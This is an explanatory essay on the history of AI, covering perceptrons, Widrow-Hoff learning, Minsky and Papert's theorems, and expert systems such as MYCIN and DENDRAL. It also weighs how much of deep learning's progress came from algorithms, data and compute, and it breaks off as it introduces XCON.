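# From Perceptrons and Expert Systems to Deep Learning: What Changed, and How Much Came from Algorithms, Data and Compute

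## What the dispute is about

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers inside a layered network of simple units. Nearly every prominent AI system of 2026 uses it, from chatbots to image recognition. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an earlier learning machine, the perceptron, which adds up weighted evidence and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. From the mid-1960s, other researchers wrote expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules written with the help of human specialists. Both fell short of what their builders had led people to expect. Deep learning took off only after 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto beat the best existing systems at recognizing objects in photographs.

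Some hold that modern AI is the neural network of the 1960s run on faster computers, others that it rests on inventions the 1960s lacked. This dispute mixes two questions. One is whether the early systems differ in kind from deep learning, meaning that they worked on another principle. The other is how much of the progress came from architecture (the layout of a network), training algorithms (the procedures that adjust it), data and computing power. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a method may be new in kind and still owe most of its success to the machines it ran on. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget" and suspect that benchmark curves cannot settle it. Rising test scores show that systems improved, but not what principle they work on.

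### The claims at their strongest

The case for continuity starts with the units of a modern network, which work much as a perceptron did. Each multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes on a simple function of the sum, and training still means making small adjustments to the weights after errors. Backpropagation, which extends this training to many layers, was in print by 1986, and MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) treated the boom of the 2010s as the delayed result of that thirty-year-old idea. Even Minsky and Papert, the perceptron's best-known critics, thought in *Perceptrons* (1969) that most and perhaps all of the more complicated decision machines share a little of its character.

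Those who see a break answer that a perceptron trains only its last layer of weights, so a designer or a random process has to supply its features, whereas a deep network learns its own. Expert systems differ even more from deep networks, because they learned nothing from data. According to a history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s "owed nothing whatsoever to statistics or probability".

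Those who credit computing power point out that the central ideas existed for decades and began to work once machines were fast enough, and that performance in one field after another has tracked the computing power used. Those who credit better methods reply that a poor method wastes a fast machine's speed, and that better methods have greatly reduced the computing needed. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, an essay that disputes the picture of progress as applying ever more compute to dumb algorithms, cites OpenAI's 2020 finding that matching AlexNet, the Toronto network, took 44 times less compute than in 2012.

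A separate essay in Communications of the ACM supports neither side. It describes a network as just a function with adjustable numbers, flexible enough to capture any relationship between inputs and outputs. On this view, recent successes reveal more about the problems people worked on and the structure of the world than about networks.

### Networks, weights and loss

MIT Technology Review uses the example of a program that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. A black-and-white picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high becomes 10,000 brightness values, one for each unit in the input layer. Every connection between this layer and the next has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. If the next layer has 1,000 units, each of them multiplies the 10,000 brightness values by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative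 sum with zero. Two output units, one for "hot dog" and one for "not hot dog", then do the same with the 1,000 results. The middle layer is called a hidden layer because the training pictures are labelled with the right final answer but not with what each middle unit should compute.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the answers are. For a language model, which predicts the next word of a text, the loss depends on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of one in four gives a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), one in two gives 0.69, and certainty gives zero. The training algorithm calculates how each weight affects the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples.

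All this is arithmetic, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total used in training is called "training compute", or "compute". The small network above has about 10 million weights. Using one weight takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more operations. As a rule of thumb, then, training takes six operations per weight per example, so a single pass through a million pictures would take about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule for language models, with pieces of text in place of pictures.

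*Dive into Deep Learning*, by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, illustrates rule-based programming with the software of an online shop, whose developers talk through the problem at a whiteboard and then write down what the program should do in each case. The textbook's online *Introduction* points out that this software follows the same logic until its developers change it, however many orders it processes, while a learning program improves as it accumulates examples. For a long time, many experts expected that enough handwritten rules would produce human-level intelligence. *What is deep learning?*, a chapter from another textbook, says this failed because nobody could work out the rules for fuzzy problems such as classifying images.

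People write the learning program too. According to Fleuret's *Deep learning*, they leave the values of its parameters open, and with very many parameters and a well-chosen type of computation, the optimization can find procedures that no one could have written by hand.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores are poor units for comparing causes of progress, because five points on one test may represent a bigger advance than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring each improvement by the extra training compute needed to match it. They called this measure the compute-equivalent gain.

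Suppose an old method needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so its gain is 4.

Davidson and colleagues instead calculate the ratio by taking a model trained with compute *C* and recording its performance without and then with the improvement. They then estimate the compute *C′* that the unimproved model would need to match the improved one, and divide *C′* by *C*. In their toy example, the unimproved model needs five times as much compute, so the gain is 5. The models must make the best use of their compute throughout, or the ratio would partly measure bad planning. They also caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything.

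Better methods cut the number of operations 44-fold. Chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have made each operation 11 times cheaper over the same years, so the two savings multiply to nearly 500-fold. One reader of *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* asked whether the 44 should be divided by 11, leaving only 4 for software, but the 44 includes no savings from hardware. "Faster computers" is shorthand for both better chips and larger budgets. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that system designers paid to expand their computing power faster than the hardware itself progressed.

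A single number can describe a method's gain only if the method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, as many researchers had assumed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues drop this assumption and write the gain as a function of compute, *f(C)*, so that the new method with compute *C/f(C)* does as well as the old one with compute *C*. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help little, or even hurt performance, until compute grows.

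The choice of reference algorithm therefore matters a good deal. Suppose a new method's gain over an old one is 4 in small training runs and 16 in large ones, and a laboratory adopts it once and afterwards only raises its budget. The laboratory's gain over the old method climbs from 4 to 16, which looks like a steady run of inventions, but its gain relative to the new method stays at 1 because nobody has invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues warn that progress can look exponential relative to one reference algorithm and be zero relative to another.

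### Why shares of credit are slippery

A gain is a comparison between two methods. It does not show how much of the credit belongs to methods and how much to machines, and dividing that credit is difficult for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a program's scores on a test are as follows.

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 15 |
| New method | 12 | 40 |

The total improvement is 30 points. If the new method is introduced first, it adds 2 points and the new computer then adds 28. If the computer comes first, it adds 5 points and the method then adds 25. It is therefore correct to say that the method contributed either 2 points or 25, depending on which change is counted first. The gains from making each change alone sum to 7 points. The remaining 23 appear only when both changes are in place, and the table gives no basis for attributing them to either one.

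Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran such an experiment with real programs. SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula come out true. The team gave old and new solvers the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. Four of the six solvers solved these numbers of problems:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
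|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| Maple (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Switching from the solver siege to Maple adds 40 solved problems on the old machine and 102 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but noted that other solvers or problem sets might give different results.

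The usual remedy is to average over the possible orders. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, state that each factor's share depends on the order in which the old is swapped for the new. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that takes the mean of what a factor adds in every possible order. Compute, data and algorithms can be ordered in six ways. The invented example has only two orders, and averaging them attributes 13.5 points to the method and 16.5 to the computer.

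The rule has attractive properties, including that the shares add up to the whole. But it is still a convention for splitting a joint product, and nobody who installed the new method on either computer would have seen a gain of 13.5. The shares also still depend on what one compares. When the rule is applied to the solvers, the computer gets the larger share between siege and Maple (87 problems, against 71 for the method), while the method gets the larger share between Grasp and Glucose (72.5, against 42.5 for the computer).

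Improvements can also overlap, so multiplying their separate gains can overstate their joint effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured a set of changes to language models one at a time and multiplied the gains to get 21.7. Making the changes together yielded a gain of only 7.9.

The estimated contribution of algorithms also depends on the performance target chosen for the comparison. An early model can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant. If the target is hard, no amount of compute the early model could have had may be enough, and algorithms then seem to explain almost everything. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the choice of target alone can change an estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress about tenfold.

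The categories also overlap. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of cleaner training data. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, goes further and suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data.

### Necessary, sufficient, or the largest cause

Much of the dispute comes from people switching between different claims about compute. Hardly anyone denies that compute was necessary, in the sense that modern results would have been out of reach without it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind the 1986 work on backpropagation, gives four reasons for the method's early disappointments in his lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times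 too slow, researchers set the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of function inside the units. If Hinton is right, compute was necessary, but more data and the two changes in method may have been necessary too.

Calling compute sufficient means that the old methods would have succeeded on modern machines without further invention. In the invented example they would not have, because the old method scores only 15 on the new computer. Grasp, given twenty years of better hardware, solved only three more problems. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron whose features each cover only a small patch of a drawing cannot tell whether the drawing is all in one piece, whatever its weights. But people who say that scale is enough are often predicting what more compute will do for today's methods. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites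 the scientists Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who summed up the industry's creed as "Scale is all you need", meaning that more data and more compute make AI better. One can accept that prediction and still think that the perceptron would have failed on any machine.

The third claim is that compute explains most of the measured gain. This is a statistical claim whose truth depends on the performance measure, the period and the rule for dividing joint effects. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in five fields, including chess and weather forecasting. They attribute to algorithms only the improvement that does not vary with computing power, so an algorithm that helped by putting more computing power to use is counted under compute.

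Even when one factor has a large share, the others can still be necessary. In the project that built the first atomic bomb, the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 percent of the money, and the laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, took 4 percent, according to a calculation by the historian Alex Wellerstein cited in the Korea Times. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Congress in 1945 that the scientists were necessary to build the bomb but could not have built it alone.

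## Neural networks of the 1960s

Whether the neural networks of the 1960s needed only faster computers depends on how they worked and which parts researchers knew how to train. Rosenblatt first described the perceptron in 1957 at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, and the US Navy paid for much of the work. He was studying memory and perception in living brains. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), he called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and left engineering uses to others.

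The early publicity for the perceptron had promised more. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote in the laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon recognize its surroundings "without any human training or control". The Conversation quotes a New York Times story from the same year, in which the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later blamed other scientists' hostility partly on such coverage, including an Oklahoma headline about a "Frankenstein Monster", and partly on the lack of mathematical rigor in his own first reports.

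### The Mark I

The standard perceptron has three layers. Sensory units register the light and dark points of a picture. Each association unit adds up the signals, some positive and some negative, from the sensory units wired to it, and switches on if the sum reaches a threshold. It acts as a feature detector, with its wiring determining which patterns switch it on. A response unit then adds up the weights of all the association units that are on and outputs yes if the total is high enough. In modern terms, the association units are a hidden layer that training does not change.

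Rosenblatt's group simulated perceptrons on ordinary computers and also built one in hardware, the Mark I. *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light sensors, in a 20-by-20 grid, where the film would normally go. The machine also had 512 association units and eight response units. Cables on a plugboard connected the sensors to the association units in an effectively random pattern. Random wiring suited a brain model because Rosenblatt wanted behavior to come from learned weights rather than built-in logic.

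Each association unit had one trainable weight, stored as the position of a small variable resistor, like the volume knob of a radio. An electric motor turned the knob, taking about 16 minutes per revolution at full voltage. The entire memory of the Mark I consisted of 512 knob positions. To train the machine, an operator showed it a picture and flipped a switch beside each response unit that was wrong. This sent a correcting voltage to the motors of the association units that were on. Every few seconds the operator checked whether the answer had changed.

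*Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961) reported that the Mark I could learn to recognize simple graphic forms. Tobermory, a later Cornell machine for recognizing sounds, had 12,000 trainable weights. As in the Mark I, all of them were between the last association units and the response units.

### Learning from mistakes

The training rule changes the weights only after a wrong answer. If the machine answers no when it should answer yes, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every association unit that was on. If it wrongly answers yes, the rule subtracts that amount from the same weights. *Ode to the Perceptron* gives the new weights as *w* + *r*(*d* − *y*)*x*, where *w* is the old weights, *x* lists the units' signals (1 for on, 0 for off), *d* is the right answer and *y* the machine's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and *r* is the fixed amount.

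Take a machine with three association units, weights that start at zero and a response unit that answers yes if the sum is above zero. With a step of 1, three pictures lead to three corrections:

| Picture | Units that are on | Right answer | Sum | Machine's answer | Weights after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | yes | 0 | no | 1, 1, 0 |
| B | 2 and 3 | no | 1 | yes | 1, 0, −1 |
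| C | 1 and 3 | yes | 0 | no | 2, 0, 0 |

When the pictures are shown a second time, the sums are 2, 0 and 2, so all three answers are right and the weights stop changing. The correction for B undid part of the correction for A, because the two pictures share unit 2. When corrections can undo each other like this, it is not obvious that the weights must eventually stop changing.

Rosenblatt proved that the perceptron's learning rule finds weights that classify all the pictures correctly after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting weights and the order of the pictures. The proof assumes that such weights exist for the association units the machine has, and that every picture keeps reappearing during training.

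A short argument, simpler than Rosenblatt's own, shows why. If the signs of the signals for every "no" picture are reversed, a right answer always means a positive sum, and every correction adds a picture's signals to the weights. Suppose that some weights *w*\*, scaled to length 1 (length is the square root of the sum of the squares), give every picture a sum of at least γ, and that no picture's signals have a length greater than *R*. The weights start at zero, and each correction moves them at least γ in the direction of *w*\*, so after *n* corrections their length is at least *n*γ. But a correction happens only when the current sum is zero or negative, so the added signals point at a right angle to the weights or partly against them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length then grows by at most *R*². After *n* corrections it is at most *nR*², so *n*²γ² cannot exceed *nR*², and *n*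 cannot exceed *R*²/γ². In the example, weights in the proportion 3, −1, −1 classify all three pictures correctly and give *R*²/γ² = 5.5, so no order of showing the pictures could have caused more than five corrections.

It matters that the rule leaves the weights unchanged after a right answer. Rosenblatt also analyzed "forced learning", in which the trainer strengthens the desired answer every time a picture appears. If two pictures from opposite classes share an association unit and one appears ten times as often, the shared weight drifts toward the more common picture's class. This drift can destroy a solution the machine already had. Rosenblatt gave the example of teaching a perceptron to tell E from X when each letter appears as often as it does in English text.

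The theorem does not guarantee that suitable weights exist. Rosenblatt showed that a perceptron can represent any classification if it has one association unit for every possible picture, but on the Mark I's grid that would take 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a 121-digit number. When there are more pictures than association units, there are always some classifications the perceptron cannot represent. As the number of pictures grows, the probability that it can represent a randomly chosen classification approaches zero.

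The theorem also does not cover pictures the machine has not seen. According to Rosenblatt, a perceptron that had learned circles and triangles in the upper half of its grid would have to learn them again in the lower half. He listed this weak generalization among five deficiencies of the three-layer design, along with excessive size and long training times. In his extreme case, adding a million digits, a perceptron taking in the whole sequence would have to represent every possible sequence of that length, while a device that adds one digit at a time needs only about 100 million states.

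### Gradient descent on one layer

In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, electrical engineers at Stanford, published a rule that looks almost the same as the perceptron rule. The perceptron rule compares the right answer with the machine's final yes or no, while theirs compares it with the sum *s*, before the threshold turns that sum into an answer. Their rule changes the weights to *w* + *r*(*d* − *s*)*x*, where *d* is +1 for yes and −1 for no.

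This change turns training into gradient descent, which lowers the loss in small steps. The loss here is half the squared error, ½(*d* − *s*)². Since *s* is the sum of the products *wᵢxᵢ*, raising the weight *wᵢ* slightly changes the loss at the rate −(*d* − *s*)*xᵢ*. Gradient descent therefore adds a small multiple of (*d* − *s*)*xᵢ* to *wᵢ*, which is the Widrow-Hoff correction.

The two rules behave differently on picture A. If the weights start at zero and the step is 0.25, the sum is 0 and the error is 1, so the weights of units 1 and 2 rise to 0.25. The sum is now 0.5, which already gives the right answer, so the perceptron rule would stop. The Widrow-Hoff rule raises both weights again, to 0.375, because the error is still 0.5. The error halves each time the picture is shown. When no weights can classify everything correctly, the perceptron rule keeps changing them forever, while the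 Widrow-Hoff rule with small enough steps comes close to the weights with the lowest average squared error. But it can misclassify a few examples that the perceptron rule would eventually get right.

Widrow and Hoff could calculate a slope because they ignored the threshold. A threshold unit's output is constant except where it jumps, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on it. If they had also ignored the thresholds in a hidden layer, the extra layer would have added nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

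Widrow's group built networks with a hidden layer, called Madalines (from "many Adalines", an Adaline being their single trainable unit). Widrow and Lehr's *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* traces the Madaline training rules to a principle of minimal disturbance. In the first version, the hidden units were trainable and a fixed logical rule, such as a majority vote, combined their outputs, whereas the perceptron had a fixed first layer and a trained last one. When the combined output was wrong, the procedure adjusted the hidden unit whose sum was closest to zero, since flipping that unit's output took the least change.

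### Attempts to train more layers

Rosenblatt knew that fixed random features were a weakness and devoted a chapter of his book to training them. He saw that this was difficult because the association units had no known correct outputs. His solution was a "back-propagating error correction procedure", which passed errors backward from the response units. The later method called backpropagation shares the name and the general idea, but uses calculus to compute how much each unit contributed to the error.

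Rosenblatt's version randomly selects which association units to change. Suppose the response unit should have output yes but did not. An association unit that was on and had a negative weight contributed to the mistake, so the procedure marks it, with a certain probability, to be turned off. A unit that was off but had a positive weight could have helped, so the procedure marks it, with a lower probability, to be turned on. Other units that were off also have a small chance of being marked to be turned on, in case they are useful later. The ordinary perceptron rule then adjusts the input weights of every marked unit.

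Rosenblatt explained the need for randomness with an example that has two inputs, two association units and two response units, in which all weights start out equal. Any fixed rule that uses only information available at each unit must then treat both association units identically forever, although the solution requires them to differ. Modern networks avoid this problem by starting from random weights.

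Rosenblatt also proved that the procedure finds a solution with probability 1 if one exists and the last layer's weights stay within bounds. This is a weak guarantee, since he noted that changing every weight at random until the errors stop would also succeed eventually. The simulations were tiny, and in one set, networks of 20 association units had to tell horizontal from vertical bars in 40 pictures. Training the first layer made little difference when each unit had four input connections. With 50 connections per unit, it raised performance from below that of the four-connection networks to above it. If the probabilities were too high, the features changed before the last layer could learn to use them, which slowed learning. Rosenblatt had no theory of how fast the procedure would learn, and its marks indicated whether a unit should switch on or off but not how much any weight mattered.

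From 1965 onward, Alexey Ivakhnenko in Kyiv used a different method to train deep networks. Each unit takes two inputs *u* and *v* and computes a polynomial, *a* + *bu* + *cv* + *du*² + *ev*² + *fuv*. Least-squares fitting finds the six coefficients that best predict the final answer, without gradual training. The procedure fits units to many pairs of inputs, tests them on data held back from the fitting and keeps the best. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the network stops growing when the error on the held-back data stops falling. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had described a network with eight layers.

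People used the method for forecasting and for modeling industrial processes, where a problem might have a dozen measurements. It was poorly suited to pictures, because a grid of 400 points has 79,800 pairs, and a pair of points carries little information about what a picture shows. The procedure also fixes each layer once it is built, so early units never adjust to suit later ones. Ivakhnenko published largely in Russian and Ukrainian, which probably limited the method's spread.

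Shun-ichi Amari, in Japan, came closest to modern training. In *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers*, Amari (1967) proved that a gradient procedure leads a linear classifier to the best possible weights under certain conditions, even when no weights separate the classes perfectly. In *Backpropagation and stochastic gradient descent method*, Amari (1993) recalled that the 1967 paper had also proposed the procedure for general multilayer networks. It applies gradient descent to the weights of every layer, one example at a time, and requires units whose output changes smoothly instead of jumping between values like the perceptron's. Amari's student Saito simulated a small network with two trainable layers, and Amari reported the result in a Japanese book in 1968.

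In principle, this method could do what Rosenblatt's could not, because the slope determines which way to change each hidden weight and by how much. But the 1967 paper was meant to clarify theory and included no striking application that might have drawn engineers' attention. Few Western researchers knew of it when others later arrived at the same idea.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Popular accounts usually reduce the book to one example, exclusive or (XOR), which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Wire the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ straight to a response unit that answers yes if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold θ. The four cases require:

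- both off, answer no: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, answer yes: *w*₁ > θ
- only the second on, answer yes: *w*₂ > θ
- both on, answer no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the lines, so more computing power would not help.

This limit was already known in 1969. Rosenblatt had remarked in 1962 that inputs wired straight to a response unit cannot represent every classification, and left the proof to the reader. A perceptron with association units can compute XOR. A unit that comes on only when both inputs are on can cancel their sum, as in *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four cases. Ivakhnenko's polynomial can take this form, so one of his units can compute XOR by itself.

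The book's main question was how much of the picture each feature must depend on. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a task as the smallest number *k* for which a perceptron can perform it using features that each depend on at most *k* points. XOR has order 2. They considered a task suitable for perceptrons if its order stays low however large the picture becomes.

Parity, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, extends XOR to many inputs and fails this test completely. Rearranging the points doesn't change their parity, so averaging a working perceptron's weights over every rearrangement gives another working perceptron, whose total depends only on the number *n* of lit points. If no feature depends on more than *k* points, that total is a polynomial in *n* of degree at most *k*. But the answer has to switch each time *n* rises by one, which happens 400 times on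 a grid of 400 points and requires a polynomial of degree at least 400. At least one feature must therefore depend on all 400 points. Minsky and Papert also showed that the weights needed for parity can grow exponentially with the number of points.

Deciding whether a drawing is connected, meaning all in one piece, has no fixed order either. A drawing of horizontal stripes separated by *m* rows is connected only if each of those rows contains at least one point that bridges the gap. Minsky and Papert proved that if the rows are wide enough, some feature must look at *m* points or more. The order of the task therefore grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of points in the picture. They also described a simple program that can decide whether a drawing is connected by moving around it and storing only two positions at a time. This contrast was central to their argument because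 it suggested that some visual tasks call for a sequence of steps.

These theorems are correct, and they do not conflict with Rosenblatt's proof that some perceptron exists for every classification, since his universal machine uses features that depend on every point. The theorems concern one trained layer on top of fixed features that each depend on a limited part of the input. The book proved very little about networks with several layers. If each unit in every layer can receive only a fixed number of inputs, a network with a fixed number of layers still computes only tasks of limited order. Without this restriction, a layered network can represent anything, which Minsky and Papert considered too general to be informative. For instance, two hidden units are enough for XOR. One turns on if at least one input is on, the other turns on if both are, and the output subtracts the second from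 the first.

It was unclear whether training could find such hidden units, and Minsky and Papert offered no theorem on this. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. They stood by the judgment in the 1988 edition.

### Did the book end the research?

According to The Open University, funding cuts affected almost every part of AI that relied on US government money, though people often credit *Perceptrons* with ending the generous funding for perceptrons. Minsky and Papert's mathematical critique of perceptrons can hardly explain cuts to approaches they favored.

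*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how an "official history" took hold, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this account owed its authority to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that programs explicit rules and symbols, as it gained institutions and control over resources. Researchers could interpret the same results quite differently, and when neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the history too. Papert mocked the standard version in his essay *One AI or Many?*, retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had a part.

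A third explanation is that the field had stopped producing results before the book came out. Widrow's group had no good way to train Madalines with several adaptive layers, and by the mid-1960s it had turned to adaptive filters for uses such as antennas and telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute, a group that had built perceptron-like machines moved on to Shakey in 1966, a mobile robot controlled largely by symbolic programs. Rosenblatt spent much of the later 1960s testing whether brain extracts from trained rats could pass on what the rats had learned. On this view, the field stalled because nobody could get larger networks to learn, and slow computers made it hard to try.

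The dates support this third account, though Minsky may still bear some responsibility. He had been criticizing perceptrons for years, and in 1961 Rosenblatt recommended one of Minsky's articles as the view of "the loyal opposition". His criticism could have steered students and money elsewhere well before 1969. But Rosenblatt's own list of deficiencies, published seven years before *Perceptrons*, already included the practical complaints about size, training time and generalization. The book probably did most harm because of what readers thought it had proved, which led them to treat the unsolved problem of training hidden layers as settled.

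Ivakhnenko and Amari did not depend on American grants, and both continued their work through the 1970s. Their methods did not become dominant in image or speech recognition in those years either, and a loss of American funding cannot fully explain this.

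## Expert systems, 1965 to the early 1990s

While Rosenblatt and Widrow were trying to make machines learn, other researchers asked specialists what they knew and wrote it down as rules. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and their colleagues at Stanford began the first expert system, DENDRAL, in 1965, the year Ivakhnenko started training deep networks in Kyiv. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in the approach, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). Ten years later the term "expert system" had nearly vanished from AI conferences. The records of the largest systems help to show whether slow computers or the method itself held expert systems back.

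### How the rules work together

An expert system has three parts: a rule base of if-then rules, a store of facts about the case at hand, and an inference engine that applies the rules to the facts. The engine contains no medical or chemical knowledge, so people can reuse it in another field by supplying new rules.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections. It used backward chaining, which starts from a question and looks for rules that could answer it. Two simplified rules, invented for illustration, are enough for a short consultation about a patient with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain:

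- Rule 1: if the meningitis is bacterial and the patient has recently had brain surgery, the cause is staphylococcus (certainty 0.8).
- Rule 2: if the spinal fluid contains many white blood cells and little sugar, the meningitis is bacterial (certainty 0.75).

To find the cause, the program tries Rule 1. This rule requires the meningitis to be bacterial, which the program has not yet established, so it tries Rule 2, which could establish it. No rule infers the white cell count or sugar level, so the program prompts the doctor for both. If the doctor reports many white cells and little sugar, the program stores "bacterial" as a fact with certainty 0.75 and returns to Rule 1. It then prompts the doctor about surgery and, if the answer is yes, concludes that staphylococcus is the cause. If the white cell count had been low, Rule 2 would have failed and the program would never have prompted the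 doctor about surgery.

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly an expert thinks the evidence supports a conclusion. MYCIN multiplied a rule's own factor by that of its least certain condition, so Rule 1 gives staphylococcus 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* says that doctors could also qualify an uncertain answer with a number from 1 to 10.

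Suppose a third rule, based on an infected wound, also points to staphylococcus, with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combined the two factors as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The first piece of evidence covers 0.6 of the distance to certainty, and the second covers half of what remains. The order of the evidence doesn't change the total, which can never exceed 1.

The same formula gives the probability that at least one of two independent events happens, and it gives wrong results when the evidence is not independent. If one rule mentions a fever and another a high temperature, each with a factor of 0.6, the program combines them into 0.84, although both describe the same symptom. The people writing the rules had to notice such overlaps themselves.

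### DENDRAL and MYCIN

DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules into fragments and measures their masses. The same atoms can often be connected in many ways. For example, 20 carbon and 42 hydrogen atoms can form 366,319 structures. DENDRAL generated possible structures, used chemists' rules to discard implausible ones, predicted the fragment masses each remaining structure would produce, and compared them with the measurements. For a few families of molecules, it did about as well as a specialist. Newell, one of the founders of AI, pointed out that DENDRAL had begun as a study of scientific induction and that searching through possible structures remained central to it, whereas MYCIN relied purely on rules.

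*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians. An earlier trial had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. This time, a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each recommended drugs based on the same written summaries. The treatment the hospital had actually given served as a tenth set of recommendations.

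Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases approved by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
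|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. MYCIN beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80, which is too few to prove it the better prescriber. The statistical test showed only that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, which is unsurprising given the student's score alone. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators, but it missed majority approval because the other four wanted a second drug as well. Still, on these cases a program made of handwritten rules matched specialists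 at a respected medical school. It also used fewer drugs than the hospital, which had given two or three in eight cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of those.

MYCIN never entered routine medical use. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. Senator adds that diagnosis takes up only a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it saved little work.

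### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components when ordering a computer, so nearly every order was unique. Before Digital built a machine, employees called technical editors had to check that the parts would work together, add missing ones and decide where everything went. Digital had repeatedly failed to automate this work with conventional programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem and built R1, which Digital called XCON.

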